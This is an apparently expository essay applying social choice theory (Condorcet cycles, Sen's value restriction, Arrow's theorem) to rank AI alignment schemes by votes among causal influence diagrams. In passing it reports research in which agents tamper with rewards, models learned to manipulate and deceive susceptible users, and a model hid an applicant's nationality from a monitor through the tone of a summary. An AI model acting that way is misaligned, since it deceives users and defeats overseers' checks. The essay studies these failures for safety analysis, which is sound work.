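# Ranking alignment schemes by a vote among causal graphs

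## How can a causal graph rank alignment schemes?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. An alignment scheme is a proposed way of training or deploying a system so that it does. In reward modelling, for instance, people give feedback on an agent's behaviour, a second model learns from it to predict what they would approve of, and the agent trains on the predictions. In debate, two systems argue for rival answers in front of a human judge, and whichever persuades the judge gets the reward. There are many other schemes, and anyone who has to fund, build or regulate one would like to know which is safest. Experiments can only partly answer this, because researchers design many of the schemes for systems more capable than those they can test today.

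A causal diagram offers a partial substitute. It shows what an agent's choices can affect and what earns the agent its reward, from which an analyst can work out which parts of the world the agent might gain by influencing. If a scheme lets an agent gain reward by interfering with its own graders, that counts against the scheme. But the verdict depends on the diagram, and people disagree about which diagram is right, such as whether the agent can alter the records that train it or change its supervisor's mind. Different diagrams can rank the schemes differently. One could treat these rankings as ballots and combine them as an election does, which raises the question of whether any method of combining them yields a single ranking that is coherent and not arbitrary. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such methods, supplies most of the tools for answering it.

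### Reading an incentive off a diagram

A group around Tom Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, developed most of the theory of these diagrams, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) is the standard statement of it. A causal influence diagram consists of nodes, which stand for variables, and arrows between them. A decision node is a variable the agent chooses, a utility node is one it tries to maximize, and every other node is a chance node. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the variable it comes from when it chooses. Any other arrow means the variable at its start can directly affect the one at its end. The graph is directed and acyclic, which means that its connections are arrows and that following them never leads back to the starting node.

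Suppose a system recommends posts to the users of a website and earns its reward from clicks. The choice of posts is the decision node, the number of clicks is the utility node, and the user's opinions are a chance node between them. Posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing opinions that then affect clicks. The designers are happy for the system to use the direct arrow from posts to clicks, but they do not want it to use the route through opinions, for example by showing material that makes users angry and therefore easier to predict.

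*Agent Incentives* formalizes this worry as an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable X if influencing X is a means to higher utility. To test for one, imagine that the agent's choice could act only on X, while everything else ran as it would under the agent's best policy. The incentive exists if, for every best policy, some choice would then change the expected utility. The definition deliberately ignores side effects. If a recommender shifts people's opinions by accident and gains nothing from the shift, it has no such incentive on their opinions.

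Applying the definition directly requires numbers for how strongly posts sway opinions and how opinions change clicks, but much of the answer doesn't depend on them. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision permits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without a path from the decision to X, the agent cannot influence X, and without a path from X to utility, it gains nothing by doing so. For the other half of the proof, they showed that whenever the full path exists, some choice of numbers for the diagram produces the incentive.

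In the recommender, the path runs from posts through the user's opinions to clicks, so the diagram permits the incentive to change opinions. Rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original preferences would predict removes this incentive. Opinions may still change, but the diagram no longer has an arrow from opinions to reward.

A path shows that an incentive is possible, but not that it exists, because the actual numbers might make X irrelevant. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) states that a diagram can establish that an agent lacks an instrumental goal, but can never establish that it has one. Counting paths therefore means counting the dangers that the diagram fails to rule out.

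Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) used the method in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* to prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback in training is perfect.

### Reward modelling, with and without one arrow

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the best-known alignment schemes, including reward modelling and debate, in this common notation. It compares the schemes but does not rank them. Its diagram of reward modelling shows how much can depend on a single arrow.

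*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training the agent and the reward model at the same time, with a person giving feedback throughout. Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the successive states of the world, A₁ and A₂ are the agent's actions, F₁ and F₂ are the person's feedback, and R₂ and R₃ are the rewards. In the 2019 diagram, the reward at each step depends on the current state and on all earlier feedback, because that feedback has shaped the reward model. The feedback at each step depends on the states and actions so far and on the person's preferences, which the agent cannot see. We can apply the single-decision test by treating the first action as the decision and holding the agent's later behaviour fixed.

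The path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ represents the intended task, in which the agent's action has a good result in the world and the reward model gives it a high reward. The path A₁ → F₁ → R₂ represents the action changing the human feedback, which changes the reward model so that it gives a higher reward. Since F₁ lies on a path from decision to utility, the diagram permits an incentive to control the feedback. Some control of that kind is harmless, as when good work earns a good rating, but the same arrow also represents flattery and deception, so the diagram doesn't distinguish them from the harmless kind.

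Now suppose that the agent's actions do not affect the feedback. Representing this requires deleting the arrow A₁ → F₁ and also breaking the path A₁ → S₂ → F₂ → R₃, in which the action changes the world, the person reacts to the changed world, and that reaction trains the reward model. The feedback therefore has to come from behaviour that the agent had no part in, such as a batch of ratings gathered before training begins. No path from the action then passes through feedback, so the conclusion is reversed. If this diagram is right, the agent has nothing to gain from influencing its raters, however capable it becomes.

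The cut has a drawback, because without fresh feedback nobody can correct the reward model. Leike and colleagues describe experiments with Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The score according to the model went up while the real game score collapsed. This failure occurs along A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the path that represents doing the task, so a test that covers only feedback misses it.

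Everitt, Carey and colleagues observe in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that most proposed defences against an agent that tampers with its reward amount to cutting an arrow in the causal graph. It is often unclear whether the cut holds. In the design that Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, the agent takes one action at each step, but the person gives feedback on a different action, sampled independently from the agent's policy. If the action taken corrupts the feedback, the corruption does not reinforce that action. The proof assumes that tampering raises or lowers the feedback on every possible query by the same amount. It therefore does not cover an agent that could corrupt feedback selectively, in favour of particular queries, and the paper concedes that many realistic forms of corruption violate the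 assumption.

There is also experimental evidence that the disputed arrows represent real effects. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate and deceive the users who were susceptible to it.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example. In the scheme it proposes, also called MONA, training rewards the agent only for its next step, and an overseer adds approval based on how useful that step looks for the future. The paper applies the path test to MONA and to ordinary reinforcement learning. At any given step, the MONA agent has a control incentive on the current state, the current reward and the current approval, while the ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and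 reward from that step to the end of the episode. At the start of a ten-step episode, that is three nodes for the MONA agent and twenty for the ordinary agent. The paper does not turn this comparison into a score, but the comparison is the closest published analogue of the count used below.

They then restored the arrow from outcomes to approval. In one of their tests, a language model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan based on the rewritten text. Nationality perfectly predicts the right answer in the data. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality in its summary without the monitor catching it, and MONA did not. But when approval came from letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its loan decision, the MONA-trained model also learned to convey nationality, through the tone of the summary.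 Making approval depend on outcomes was enough to remove MONA's advantage.

### Why the voter is a hypothesis

A causal graph describes one alignment scheme, so it cannot provide a ranking for a vote. The graph of debate has two competing systems and a judge, the graph of reward modelling has a stream of feedback, and neither includes the other scheme as a candidate.

An analyst can rank the schemes using a set of answers to causal questions that bear on all of them, such as whether an agent's actions can reach the stored feedback, or whether its outputs can change how the overseer will judge later. A structural hypothesis, which serves as the voter, is one complete set of answers to the disputed questions. Given those answers, the analyst can draw a diagram of every scheme with the disputed arrows present or absent, then apply the path test to each diagram and rank the schemes by the results.

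A hypothesis needs to specify only the disputed arrows. *Agent Incentives* describes a method that requires the causal relations to be known, but notes that many of them follow directly from how engineers build the agent and its objective. The remaining arrows tend to concern the world in which the system operates. In their paper on tampering, Everitt and colleagues show that several reassuring results depend on the absence of such arrows. One assumption is that the agent's reward function is private, so nothing in the environment responds to it. That fails if, for example, the agent can alter its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate with them. The assumptions may not fully hold in many settings, as they acknowledge, so two careful analysts could agree on all of a scheme's code and still draw different graphs for it.

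### A running example

The schemes and numbers that follow are inventions. They are stipulated so that the voting problem is easy to see, and they are not findings about any real proposal. There are three schemes, A, B and C, and two disputed arrows:

- Edge e1 lets the agent's actions reach stored feedback.
- Edge e2 lets the agent's outputs change the overseer's later judgment.

Hypothesis H1 has neither edge, H2 has only e1, and H3 has both. The example omits the fourth combination, e2 alone, assuming that no analyst finds it plausible. The unsafe-node count is the number of variables the agent should leave alone but on which the diagram permits an instrumental control incentive. A lower count is better. The count excludes the task because the agent is supposed to influence it.

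Scheme A trains the agent on feedback gathered in advance. The stored feedback feeds a training set, the training set shapes a reward model, and the reward model pays the agent. All three are things the agent should leave alone. Under H1 the agent's action has no arrow into this chain, so no path from decision to utility passes through it and the count is 0. Now add e1. It is a single arrow, from the action to the stored feedback, but the rest of the chain was already in place and already led to the reward. The path becomes

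action → stored feedback → training set → reward model → reward

and the count jumps from 0 to 3. Adding e2 as well makes no difference, because scheme A never consults the overseer again.

In scheme B, a live overseer reads the agent's summary of its own work and scores it. The agent could slant the summary, so there is one unsafe node under every hypothesis. Edge e1 adds no unsafe nodes because scheme B keeps no stored feedback that affects the reward. Edge e2 adds three. It runs from the agent's output to the overseer's beliefs, which affect the overseer's standards, and those affect the later verdicts that determine the reward. With e2, the total is 4 unsafe nodes.

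Scheme C uses no human feedback. A sensor measures how well the task went, a log records the measurement, and the reward depends on the log. The agent might interfere with the sensor or the log, so the count is 2. Neither disputed edge affects this count.

| Hypothesis | Disputed edges present | A | B | C | Ranking, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | none | 0 | 1 | 2 | A > B > C |
| H2 | e1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | B > C > A |
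| H3 | e1 and e2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | C > A > B |

Each scheme comes first once, second once and last once.

Counting nodes is itself a choice, and a fairly crude one. It treats every unsafe node as equally bad, so that tampering with a log weighs as much as reshaping a person's beliefs. The diagrams offer no way to do better unaided: as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the graphical test is silent on the relative strength of incentives. (Comparing amounts of harm across hypotheses is an alternative to counting, with difficulties of its own.)

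The count also depends on how much detail the modeller draws. In their comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues point out that the modeller can usually split one variable into several or merge several into one. If someone redraws scheme A with its stored feedback, training set and reward model as a single node called "the reward process", its counts become 0, 1 and 1. Scheme A is then safest under H1 and H3 and ties with B for safest under H2. The disagreement about the best scheme almost disappears, even though nobody's causal beliefs have changed. A count is therefore meaningful only if the analyst fixes a level of detail for all the schemes beforehand. The example keeps the drawing fixed as described above.

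A profile is the list of rankings, one from each structural hypothesis; here it is A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns one overall ranking. One such rule, though an unattractive one, is to follow a single favoured hypothesis. The obvious alternative is to go by majority between each pair of schemes, but on this profile that produces a Condorcet cycle, in which most hypotheses rank A above B, most rank B above C, and most rank C above A.

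No published study appears to rank alignment schemes by a vote among causal graphs, but two papers come closest. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies voting theory to alignment, but its voters are the people whose judgments train a model. It also proposes that developers disclose the rule they use to combine those judgments. *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) addresses decisions made without knowing the causal graph. It assigns probabilities to the candidate causal models and picks the action with the best expected result. This requires a probability for each model and a value for each outcome, whereas a vote can use just each hypothesis's ranking of the schemes.

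## How can a majority of graphs contradict itself?

Pairwise majority compares the schemes two at a time and ranks one above the other when more hypotheses rank it higher. In the running example, H1 and H3 rank A above B, so A beats B by two to one. H1 and H2 rank B above C, so B beats C by two to one. H2 and H3 rank C above A, so C beats A by two to one, even though A beats B and B beats C.

Each hypothesis ranks the schemes consistently, but combining them produces a contradiction because a different two of the three hypotheses form the majority for each pair of schemes. An analyst can't pick a scheme from these results, since for every scheme there is another that two of the three hypotheses rank as safer. An analyst who doesn't notice the cycle may do worse, by picking a scheme that won only because of the order of the comparisons, which has nothing to do with safety. Comparing A with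 B first, and then the winner with C, leads to C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B.

The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in a 1785 essay on majority decisions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, one third of a group prefers x to y to z, another third prefers y to z to x, and the last third prefers z to x to y. Majorities of two thirds then favour x over y, y over z, and z over x. The group therefore has no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other option in pairwise votes. The rankings of H1, H2 and H3 are the same as these apart from the letters.

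### How often random rankings cycle

Three schemes have six possible rankings, so three hypotheses can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A occurs exactly when the hypotheses give the three rankings of the running example, one each (the proof is below). There are six ways to assign those rankings to the hypotheses. The opposite cycle can also occur in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or about 5.6%, contain a cycle.

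The share grows with the number of schemes. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) collects the known figures for when every voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. The table gives some of these figures, with hypotheses as the voters.

| Number of schemes | Chance of a Condorcet winner, three hypotheses | Chance of a Condorcet winner, very many hypotheses | Chance of a complete majority ranking, very many hypotheses |
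|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| 4 | 89% | 82% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% | 53% |

The last two columns differ because one scheme can beat all the others while the schemes below it form a cycle. Such a cycle rules out a full ranking, but it doesn't matter to someone who only has to choose one scheme. With five schemes and many random hypotheses, a full ranking exists only slightly more than half the time.

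An analyst is more likely to have a few hypotheses and a long list of schemes. Robert May and Lisa Sauermann studied that case, and *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) restates their result. With three voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of options n grows, so quadrupling a long list roughly halves the chance. With five voters, it shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n^(2/3).

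With three schemes, cycles occur in only about 9% of large random profiles, even though two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise winners, or 25%, are cycles. Harrison-Trainor attributes this to the consistency of the individual ballots. If A beats B, that is some evidence that A ranks high on many ballots, which makes A more likely to beat C too.

Real hypotheses agree on most of the causal structure and differ on a few arrows, so their rankings are not random. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand et al., 2025) also considers a model in which every ballot is a noisy copy of one reference ranking. In that model, the probability that the reference ranking's top option is the Condorcet winner approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Structural hypotheses don't fit this model either, because they differ in a systematic way, and each disputed arrow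 may damage a different scheme. An analyst therefore can't count on avoiding cycles by collecting more hypotheses. Since neither model is much help in estimating how often causal graphs would produce a cycle, it is better to examine what the graphs themselves allow.

### What an extra arrow can do

Causal diagrams do constrain the votes in one respect. The path test of Everitt and colleagues depends only on the directed paths from the decision to utility. Adding an arrow keeps every existing path and may create new ones, so it can add variables to the set that the agent might gain by controlling but cannot remove any. A scheme's unsafe-node count therefore never falls when an arrow is added.

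Response incentives behave differently, because an extra arrow can remove one. Everitt and colleagues define a response incentive as existing on X if every optimal policy reacts to changes in X. Suppose a system chooses a treatment after observing a symptom, and the symptom matters only as a sign of the underlying disease. The best policy has to respond to the symptom. If an added arrow lets the system observe the disease directly, the symptom adds no useful information, so an optimal policy can ignore it and the response incentive disappears. A ranking based on response incentives would therefore lack even the constraint that control incentives provide.

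The hypotheses in the running example are nested: each contains all the disputed arrows of the one before. From H1 to H3, A's count goes 0, 3, 3; B's goes 1, 1, 4; and C's stays at 2. No count falls, so the example obeys the constraint, but the majority ranking still cycles.

This happens because the constraint compares a scheme with itself under different hypotheses, while a ballot compares different schemes under the same hypothesis. Although each count moves in only one direction, the difference between two counts can rise and then fall. Edge e1 raises A's count above B's and C's, which moves A from first place to last. Edge e2 then raises B's count above C's and A's, which moves B from first place to last. A is therefore above B under H1, below it under H2 and above it again under H3.

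In fact, the constraint doesn't exclude any profile at all. Take any list of rankings of m schemes and number the hypotheses 0, 1, 2 and so on. Under hypothesis j, give each scheme the count

m × j + (its place in ranking j).

Lower counts are better, so these counts reproduce ranking j. From one hypothesis to the next, a scheme's count changes by m plus the change in its place. A scheme can climb at most m − 1 places, so its count always rises by at least 1. For the three rankings of the running example, the counts are 1, 6, 8 for A; 2, 4, 9 for B; and 3, 5, 7 for C. An analyst can also draw diagrams with these counts if, in each scheme's diagram, the new arrow for each hypothesis runs from the action into a new chain of variables that leads to the reward and is as long as the required increase in the count.

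A stronger assumption about the arrows prevents cycles among nested graphs. Suppose the analyst can order the schemes by sensitivity, so that every added arrow adds at least as many unsafe nodes to a more sensitive scheme as to a less sensitive one. As arrows accumulate, the more sensitive scheme's count minus the less sensitive scheme's count never falls, so the two schemes change places at most once. Such a profile is called single-crossing, which means that the voters can be lined up so that every pair of options changes places at most once along the line.

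*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives a short proof that the majority ranking never cycles when an odd number of voters have single-crossing preferences. If the middle hypothesis in the line ranks X above Y, all the hypotheses on at least one side of it do too, because X and Y change places at most once along the line. Together with the middle hypothesis, these form a majority. This holds for every pair, so the majority ranking is the middle hypothesis's ranking. For nested graphs, the vote therefore amounts to adopting the graph with the median number of disputed arrows.

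The running example fails this condition because A is more sensitive than B to e1 and less sensitive than B to e2. Such failures are probably common, because alignment schemes differ in which part of the training process they expose to the agent. A scheme that relies on stored records is sensitive to a different kind of arrow than one that relies on a live judge.

### Conditions on the rankings that prevent cycles

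Other conditions apply whether or not the graphs are nested. Their proofs use the fact that a group containing more than half of the hypotheses must share a member with any group containing at least half of them.

Suppose that a majority ranks A above B and a majority ranks B above C, but no majority ranks A above C. If no hypothesis has ties in its ranking, then at least half of the hypotheses rank C above A. Each two of these three groups overlap:

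- Some hypothesis ranks A above B and B above C, so its ranking is A > B > C.
- Some hypothesis ranks B above C and C above A, so its ranking is B > C > A.
- Some hypothesis ranks C above A and A above B, so its ranking is C > A > B.

Every failure of this kind therefore contains the three rankings of the running example, perhaps with the schemes renamed, which is why only 12 of the 216 profiles produce a cycle.

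The economist Amartya Sen turned this into a general condition in 1966. A profile is value-restricted if every set of three schemes includes one that no hypothesis ranks best of the three, one that none ranks in the middle, or one that none ranks worst. In the three rankings above, each scheme comes first, second and third once, so a value-restricted profile cannot contain all three rankings. In such a profile, therefore, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. This rules out longer cycles too, because applying the step repeatedly around a cycle would end with a scheme beating itself.

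The best-known condition, single-peakedness, is older and easier to picture. In 1948 Duncan Black considered votes on a quantity such as a tax rate, where each voter has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line so that every voter's ranking has this shape. Equivalently, for any three options, no voter ranks the one in the middle of the line last. Single-peaked profiles are therefore value-restricted, and the proof above covers them. When the number of voters is odd and they are ordered by the positions of their favourites, the middle voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. Against any option to its left, it has the support of the middle voter and everyone further right, which is a majority. The same holds in reverse for any option to its right.

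One natural way to place alignment schemes on a line is by the amount of human involvement. C uses no human feedback, A uses a batch gathered in advance, and B uses a live overseer, so the order is C, A, B. H1 and H3 fit this order, but H2 ranks B first, C second and A last, which puts both ends above the middle. Under H2 the agent can tamper with stored feedback but cannot sway the overseer, so A is the worst of the three. No other order would work either, because whichever scheme is in the middle comes last under some hypothesis. If H2 had ranked A second instead of last, the profile would be single-peaked and the majority ranking would be A > B > C.

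Single-peakedness therefore requires the danger to vary smoothly along one dimension, with no causal arrow that singles out a scheme in the middle. That might hold for versions of one scheme that differ only in how often a person gives feedback, but it is much less plausible for schemes that work in different ways.

Group separability, a condition from the economist Ken-ichi Inada, suits schemes that come in families. It requires that every set of two or more schemes can be split into two groups so that each hypothesis ranks all of one group above all of the other. Hypotheses may disagree about which group is better. Suppose they disagree about whether human judges are easier to corrupt than automatic sensors. One hypothesis might rank every scheme with a human judge above every scheme with a sensor, and another might do the reverse. If we take two schemes from one family and one from the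 other, neither hypothesis ranks the single scheme between the other two, so the three schemes satisfy Sen's condition. The schemes within each family must also split in this way.

### When only one scheme moves

Sen's condition also gives analysts a test they can often apply by looking at the diagrams. If all the disputed arrows affect the position of one scheme, M, and the other schemes keep the same order under every hypothesis, no strict majority cycle can arise.

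To prove it, take any three schemes. If M is not among them, all the hypotheses rank them in the same order. If M is among them, call the other two X and Y, where every hypothesis ranks X above Y. The only possible rankings are M > X > Y, X > M > Y and X > Y > M. Scheme X is never last, so the three satisfy Sen's condition.

With an odd number of hypotheses, the majority ranking keeps the fixed order and puts M at its median position. For example, suppose M is A, B is always above C, and A is first under two hypotheses, second under one and third under two. A's median position is second, so the majority ranking is B > A > C. The pairwise votes agree, since three of the five hypotheses rank B above A and three rank A above C.

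To rule out a cycle, every disputed arrow must move the same scheme. In the running example, each disputed arrow changes the count of only one scheme, but e1 moves A and e2 moves B, and two moving schemes are enough for a cycle. If everyone agreed that the agent's outputs cannot change the overseer's later judgment, e2 would no longer be disputed. B would then always rank above C and only A would move, so there could be no cycle, however many hypotheses the analyst added about how far the agent can reach into A's stored feedback.

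An arrow can affect a scheme only if the scheme's diagram contains the variables at both ends of the arrow. So the first step is to check which schemes use the disputed part of the training process. If only one does, the majority will have no cycles, and the analyst can know this without working out the rankings.

### Testing a set of graphs

Where several schemes move, the analyst has to draw every scheme under every hypothesis at the agreed level of detail, count the unsafe nodes and list the different rankings that result. For each set of three schemes, the analyst then notes which ever come first, second or third among the three. The set passes if at least one of the three is never first, never second or never third. Ten schemes give 120 such sets, which a computer can check quickly. The analyst can also quickly rule out single-peakedness if three different schemes each come last under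 some hypothesis, because in a single-peaked profile only the two schemes at the ends of the line can come last.

Few collections of rankings are value-restricted when there are many schemes. According to Elkind and colleagues, a value-restricted profile can contain at most 4 of the 6 possible rankings of three schemes, 9 of the 24 rankings of four, and 45 of the 720 rankings of six. An analyst who considers many independent causal disputes will probably exceed these limits, or produce a forbidden combination of rankings well before reaching them.

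Counting the votes is an easy way to check for a cycle, but the result applies only to the current list of hypotheses. Sen's condition is a more general test because it depends on which rankings occur, not on how many hypotheses support each one. If a profile passes, it will stay free of cycles when the analyst duplicates hypotheses, removes some or gives them unequal credence. If it fails, Elkind and colleagues show that the same rankings will produce a cycle for some numbers of voters. Suppose three hypotheses rank A > B > C, one ranks B > C > A and one ranks C > A > B. The majority ranking is A > B > C, with no cycle. But if the first three turn out to be a single hypothesis drawn in slightly different ways, and the analyst removes the two duplicates, the remaining three hypotheses produce the cycle in the running example.

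Ties within a single ranking need care. Unsafe-node counts are small whole numbers, so two schemes will often have the same count, and the proofs above assume that they don't. Suppose that in scheme C the overseer sometimes recalibrates the sensor, so that e2 adds one unsafe node to it. Under H3, schemes A and C now both have a count of 3, and B has 4. Breaking the tie in favour of A gives the majority ranking A > B > C, but breaking it in favour of C brings back the cycle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) applied these conditions to benchmarks that rank AI models on several metrics. They broke ties alphabetically, then in reverse alphabetical order, and then at random. An analyst of causal graphs could do the same and distrust any result that depends on the tie-breaking rule.

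Two schemes can also tie in the vote itself when the number of hypotheses is even. The running example left out the hypothesis that has e2 but not e1. Under that hypothesis the counts are 0 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, so the ranking is A > C > B. When this fourth hypothesis is included, A beats B by three votes to one, but B ties with C and C ties with A. This removes the cycle, but there is still no coherent ranking, because C cannot be level with both A and B if A is above B.

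Even a value-restricted profile can fail to produce a complete ranking. If two hypotheses rank B > A > C and two rank C > B > A, all four place B above A, but C ties with both. Sen's condition rules out cycles of strict majorities for any number of hypotheses, but a complete ranking also requires no ties, which an odd number of equally weighted hypotheses guarantees. Adding a hypothesis only to make the number odd would let it decide every tied pair, so reporting the tie is more honest.

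A profile that fails all of these tests may still have a coherent majority ranking, as Gordienko and colleagues found for dozens of their datasets. They recommend then counting the pairwise votes directly. If the votes give a complete ranking, the analyst can report it, though without any assurance that it would stay the same if the hypotheses changed. If they don't, the analyst next looks for a Condorcet winner. If there is none, the analyst can take the smallest group of schemes in which every member beats every scheme outside the group, and choose among them on other grounds. With a long list of schemes, this may eliminate most of them. In the running example, the smallest such group is A, B and C, so the majority vote eliminates nothing.

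## Does Arrow's theorem apply when the voters are graphs?

Pairwise majority gives no ranking in the running example, but many other rules do. An analyst could award points for each place, follow one favoured hypothesis, or list the schemes alphabetically. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible profile into a single ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. He had in mind people choosing among policies or candidates. Whether the theorem also limits a vote among causal graphs depends mainly on one condition, which requires the rule to handle any rankings the voters might conceivably have.

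### The five conditions

The theorem concerns three or more options and a finite number of voters. Here the options are alignment schemes and the voters are structural hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in the form that has become standard:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule accepts every possible profile, including profiles whose rankings contain ties.
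- **Social ordering.** The output is always a ranking of all the schemes, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every hypothesis ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If every hypothesis orders X and Y the same way in one profile as in another, the overall rankings for the two profiles also order X and Y the same way.
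- **Non-dictatorship.** No hypothesis is a dictator. A dictator is a hypothesis that the overall ranking follows, in every profile, whenever it ranks one scheme strictly above another.

No rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority violates social ordering, as the running example shows. Always adopting H1's ranking makes H1 a dictator. The Borda count, which gives each scheme points for its position in each ranking and adds them up, violates independence. Ranking the schemes alphabetically violates weak Pareto.

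### Why the conditions conflict

One well-known proof calls a set of hypotheses decisive for X over Y if the overall ranking puts X above Y whenever every hypothesis in the set does, whatever the other hypotheses imply. By weak Pareto, the set of all hypotheses is decisive for every pair. The proof shrinks this set until one hypothesis remains.

It begins by showing that a coalition with power over one pair of schemes has power over every pair. Suppose the overall ranking puts X above Y whenever every member of a coalition G does and every other hypothesis puts Y above X. Now consider a profile in which the members of G rank X > Y > Z, while the others put Y first and order X and Z in any way. The overall ranking puts X above Y by assumption, and Y above Z because every hypothesis does. A ranking has no cycles, so X is also above Z. By independence, this result does not depend on where the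 hypotheses rank Y. G is therefore decisive for X over Z, even if every other hypothesis disagrees. Repeating the argument with the schemes in other roles extends G's power to every pair.

The running example supplies the rest of the proof. Recall that H1 ranks A > B > C, H2 ranks B > C > A, and H3 ranks C > A > B. Suppose that H1 and H2 together are decisive. Both rank B above C, so the overall ranking does too. That leaves A to be placed:

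- If A goes above C, the overall ranking follows H1 against both H2 and H3. H1's power then spreads to every pair, so H1 is a dictator.
- If A doesn't go above C, it must be below B. The overall ranking then follows H2 against both H1 and H3, so H2 is a dictator.

With more hypotheses, we can split any decisive coalition into two parts. One part gets H1's ranking, the other gets H2's, and every hypothesis outside the coalition gets H3's. By the same reasoning, one of the two parts is decisive. Because the number of hypotheses is finite, repeated splitting ends with a single decisive hypothesis.

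Every other rule that meets the remaining conditions also fails on the profile in the running example, so the cycle is not only a defect of majority voting. The argument also doesn't depend on anything specific to preferences. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) proves a more general theorem about combining directed graphs. Arrow's theorem is a special case because a ranking is itself a graph, with an arrow from each option to the options below it.

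But the proof moves between many profiles, and each step assumes that the hypotheses could have ranked the schemes however that step requires.

### Four conditions that mostly carry over

Weak Pareto is, if anything, more compelling for graphs than for people. If X has fewer unsafe nodes than Y under every hypothesis on the list, and one of those hypotheses is correct, then X actually has fewer unsafe nodes. A rule that ranked Y higher would be wrong by the analyst's own measure. A unanimous ranking can be wrong only if the list omits the true hypothesis.

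Independence has less support. Arrow defended it partly on the grounds that nobody can observe people's preferences about unavailable options. But an analyst can diagram a scheme that nobody could build and count its unsafe nodes. Another defence is that rules violating independence let voters gain by misreporting their preferences. The path test gives the same ranking whatever anyone hopes for, although an analyst could still choose the list of hypotheses to suit a favourite scheme. The remaining defence is the intuition that a comparison of A with B should depend only on what the hypotheses imply about A and B. That is plausible, but C's position may also indicate how far apart A and B are, and independence forbids using that information.

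A voting rule can violate non-dictatorship even when no voter has special power. For example, when nested hypotheses have single-crossing rankings, the majority always agrees with the hypothesis that has the median number of disputed arrows. On a domain consisting only of such profiles, that hypothesis is a dictator by Arrow's definition, although it has one vote like the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, a committee of three in which one member always copies a neighbour's preferences. That member is always in the majority and so counts as a dictator, but has no control over anything.

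We could instead relax social ordering by requiring only that "strictly above" be transitive. X could then be level with Y, and Y with Z, while X is above Z. Amartya Sen showed that some rules meet this weaker requirement along with Arrow's other conditions. Allan Gibbard then showed that all such rules are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the overall ranking follows a fixed group of voters whenever they agree, and it never goes against the strict preference of any member of the group. If the group consists of all three hypotheses in the running example, the rule places one scheme above another only when all three do. They agree on no pair, so A, B and C are all level.

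### Why a graph's ranking cannot vary

Unrestricted domain carries over much less well. Voters in an election could have held other views, so a rule chosen beforehand has to work for whatever ballots come in. But the ranking implied by a structural hypothesis is fixed once the analyst has chosen the level of detail. For example, the answers to the causal questions under H2 imply the ranking B > C > A, and a diagram in which A did better would represent either a different hypothesis or a different scheme.

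If ties are allowed, each voter can rank three schemes in 13 ways, so an unrestricted domain with three voters contains 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. With these schemes and hypotheses, only one of those profiles can occur.

Philosophers have debated the same difficulty in choosing between scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no unique algorithm tells them how to weigh these criteria. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treated each criterion as a voter that ranks the theories, and argued that Arrow's conditions are reasonable here too. For example, even accuracy should not be a dictator, because data contain errors and a theory that fits the data perfectly will also fit the errors. Kuhn believed that there were many acceptable algorithms and no way to single one out, but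 if Arrow's conditions apply, his theorem implies that there are none.

Okasha saw no general reason to restrict the rankings that the criteria might supply. He preferred to escape Arrow's theorem by using measured amounts instead of ranks, which Jacob Stegenga thought would seldom be possible. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, used a miniature model of science to argue that the unrestricted domain is unrealistic.

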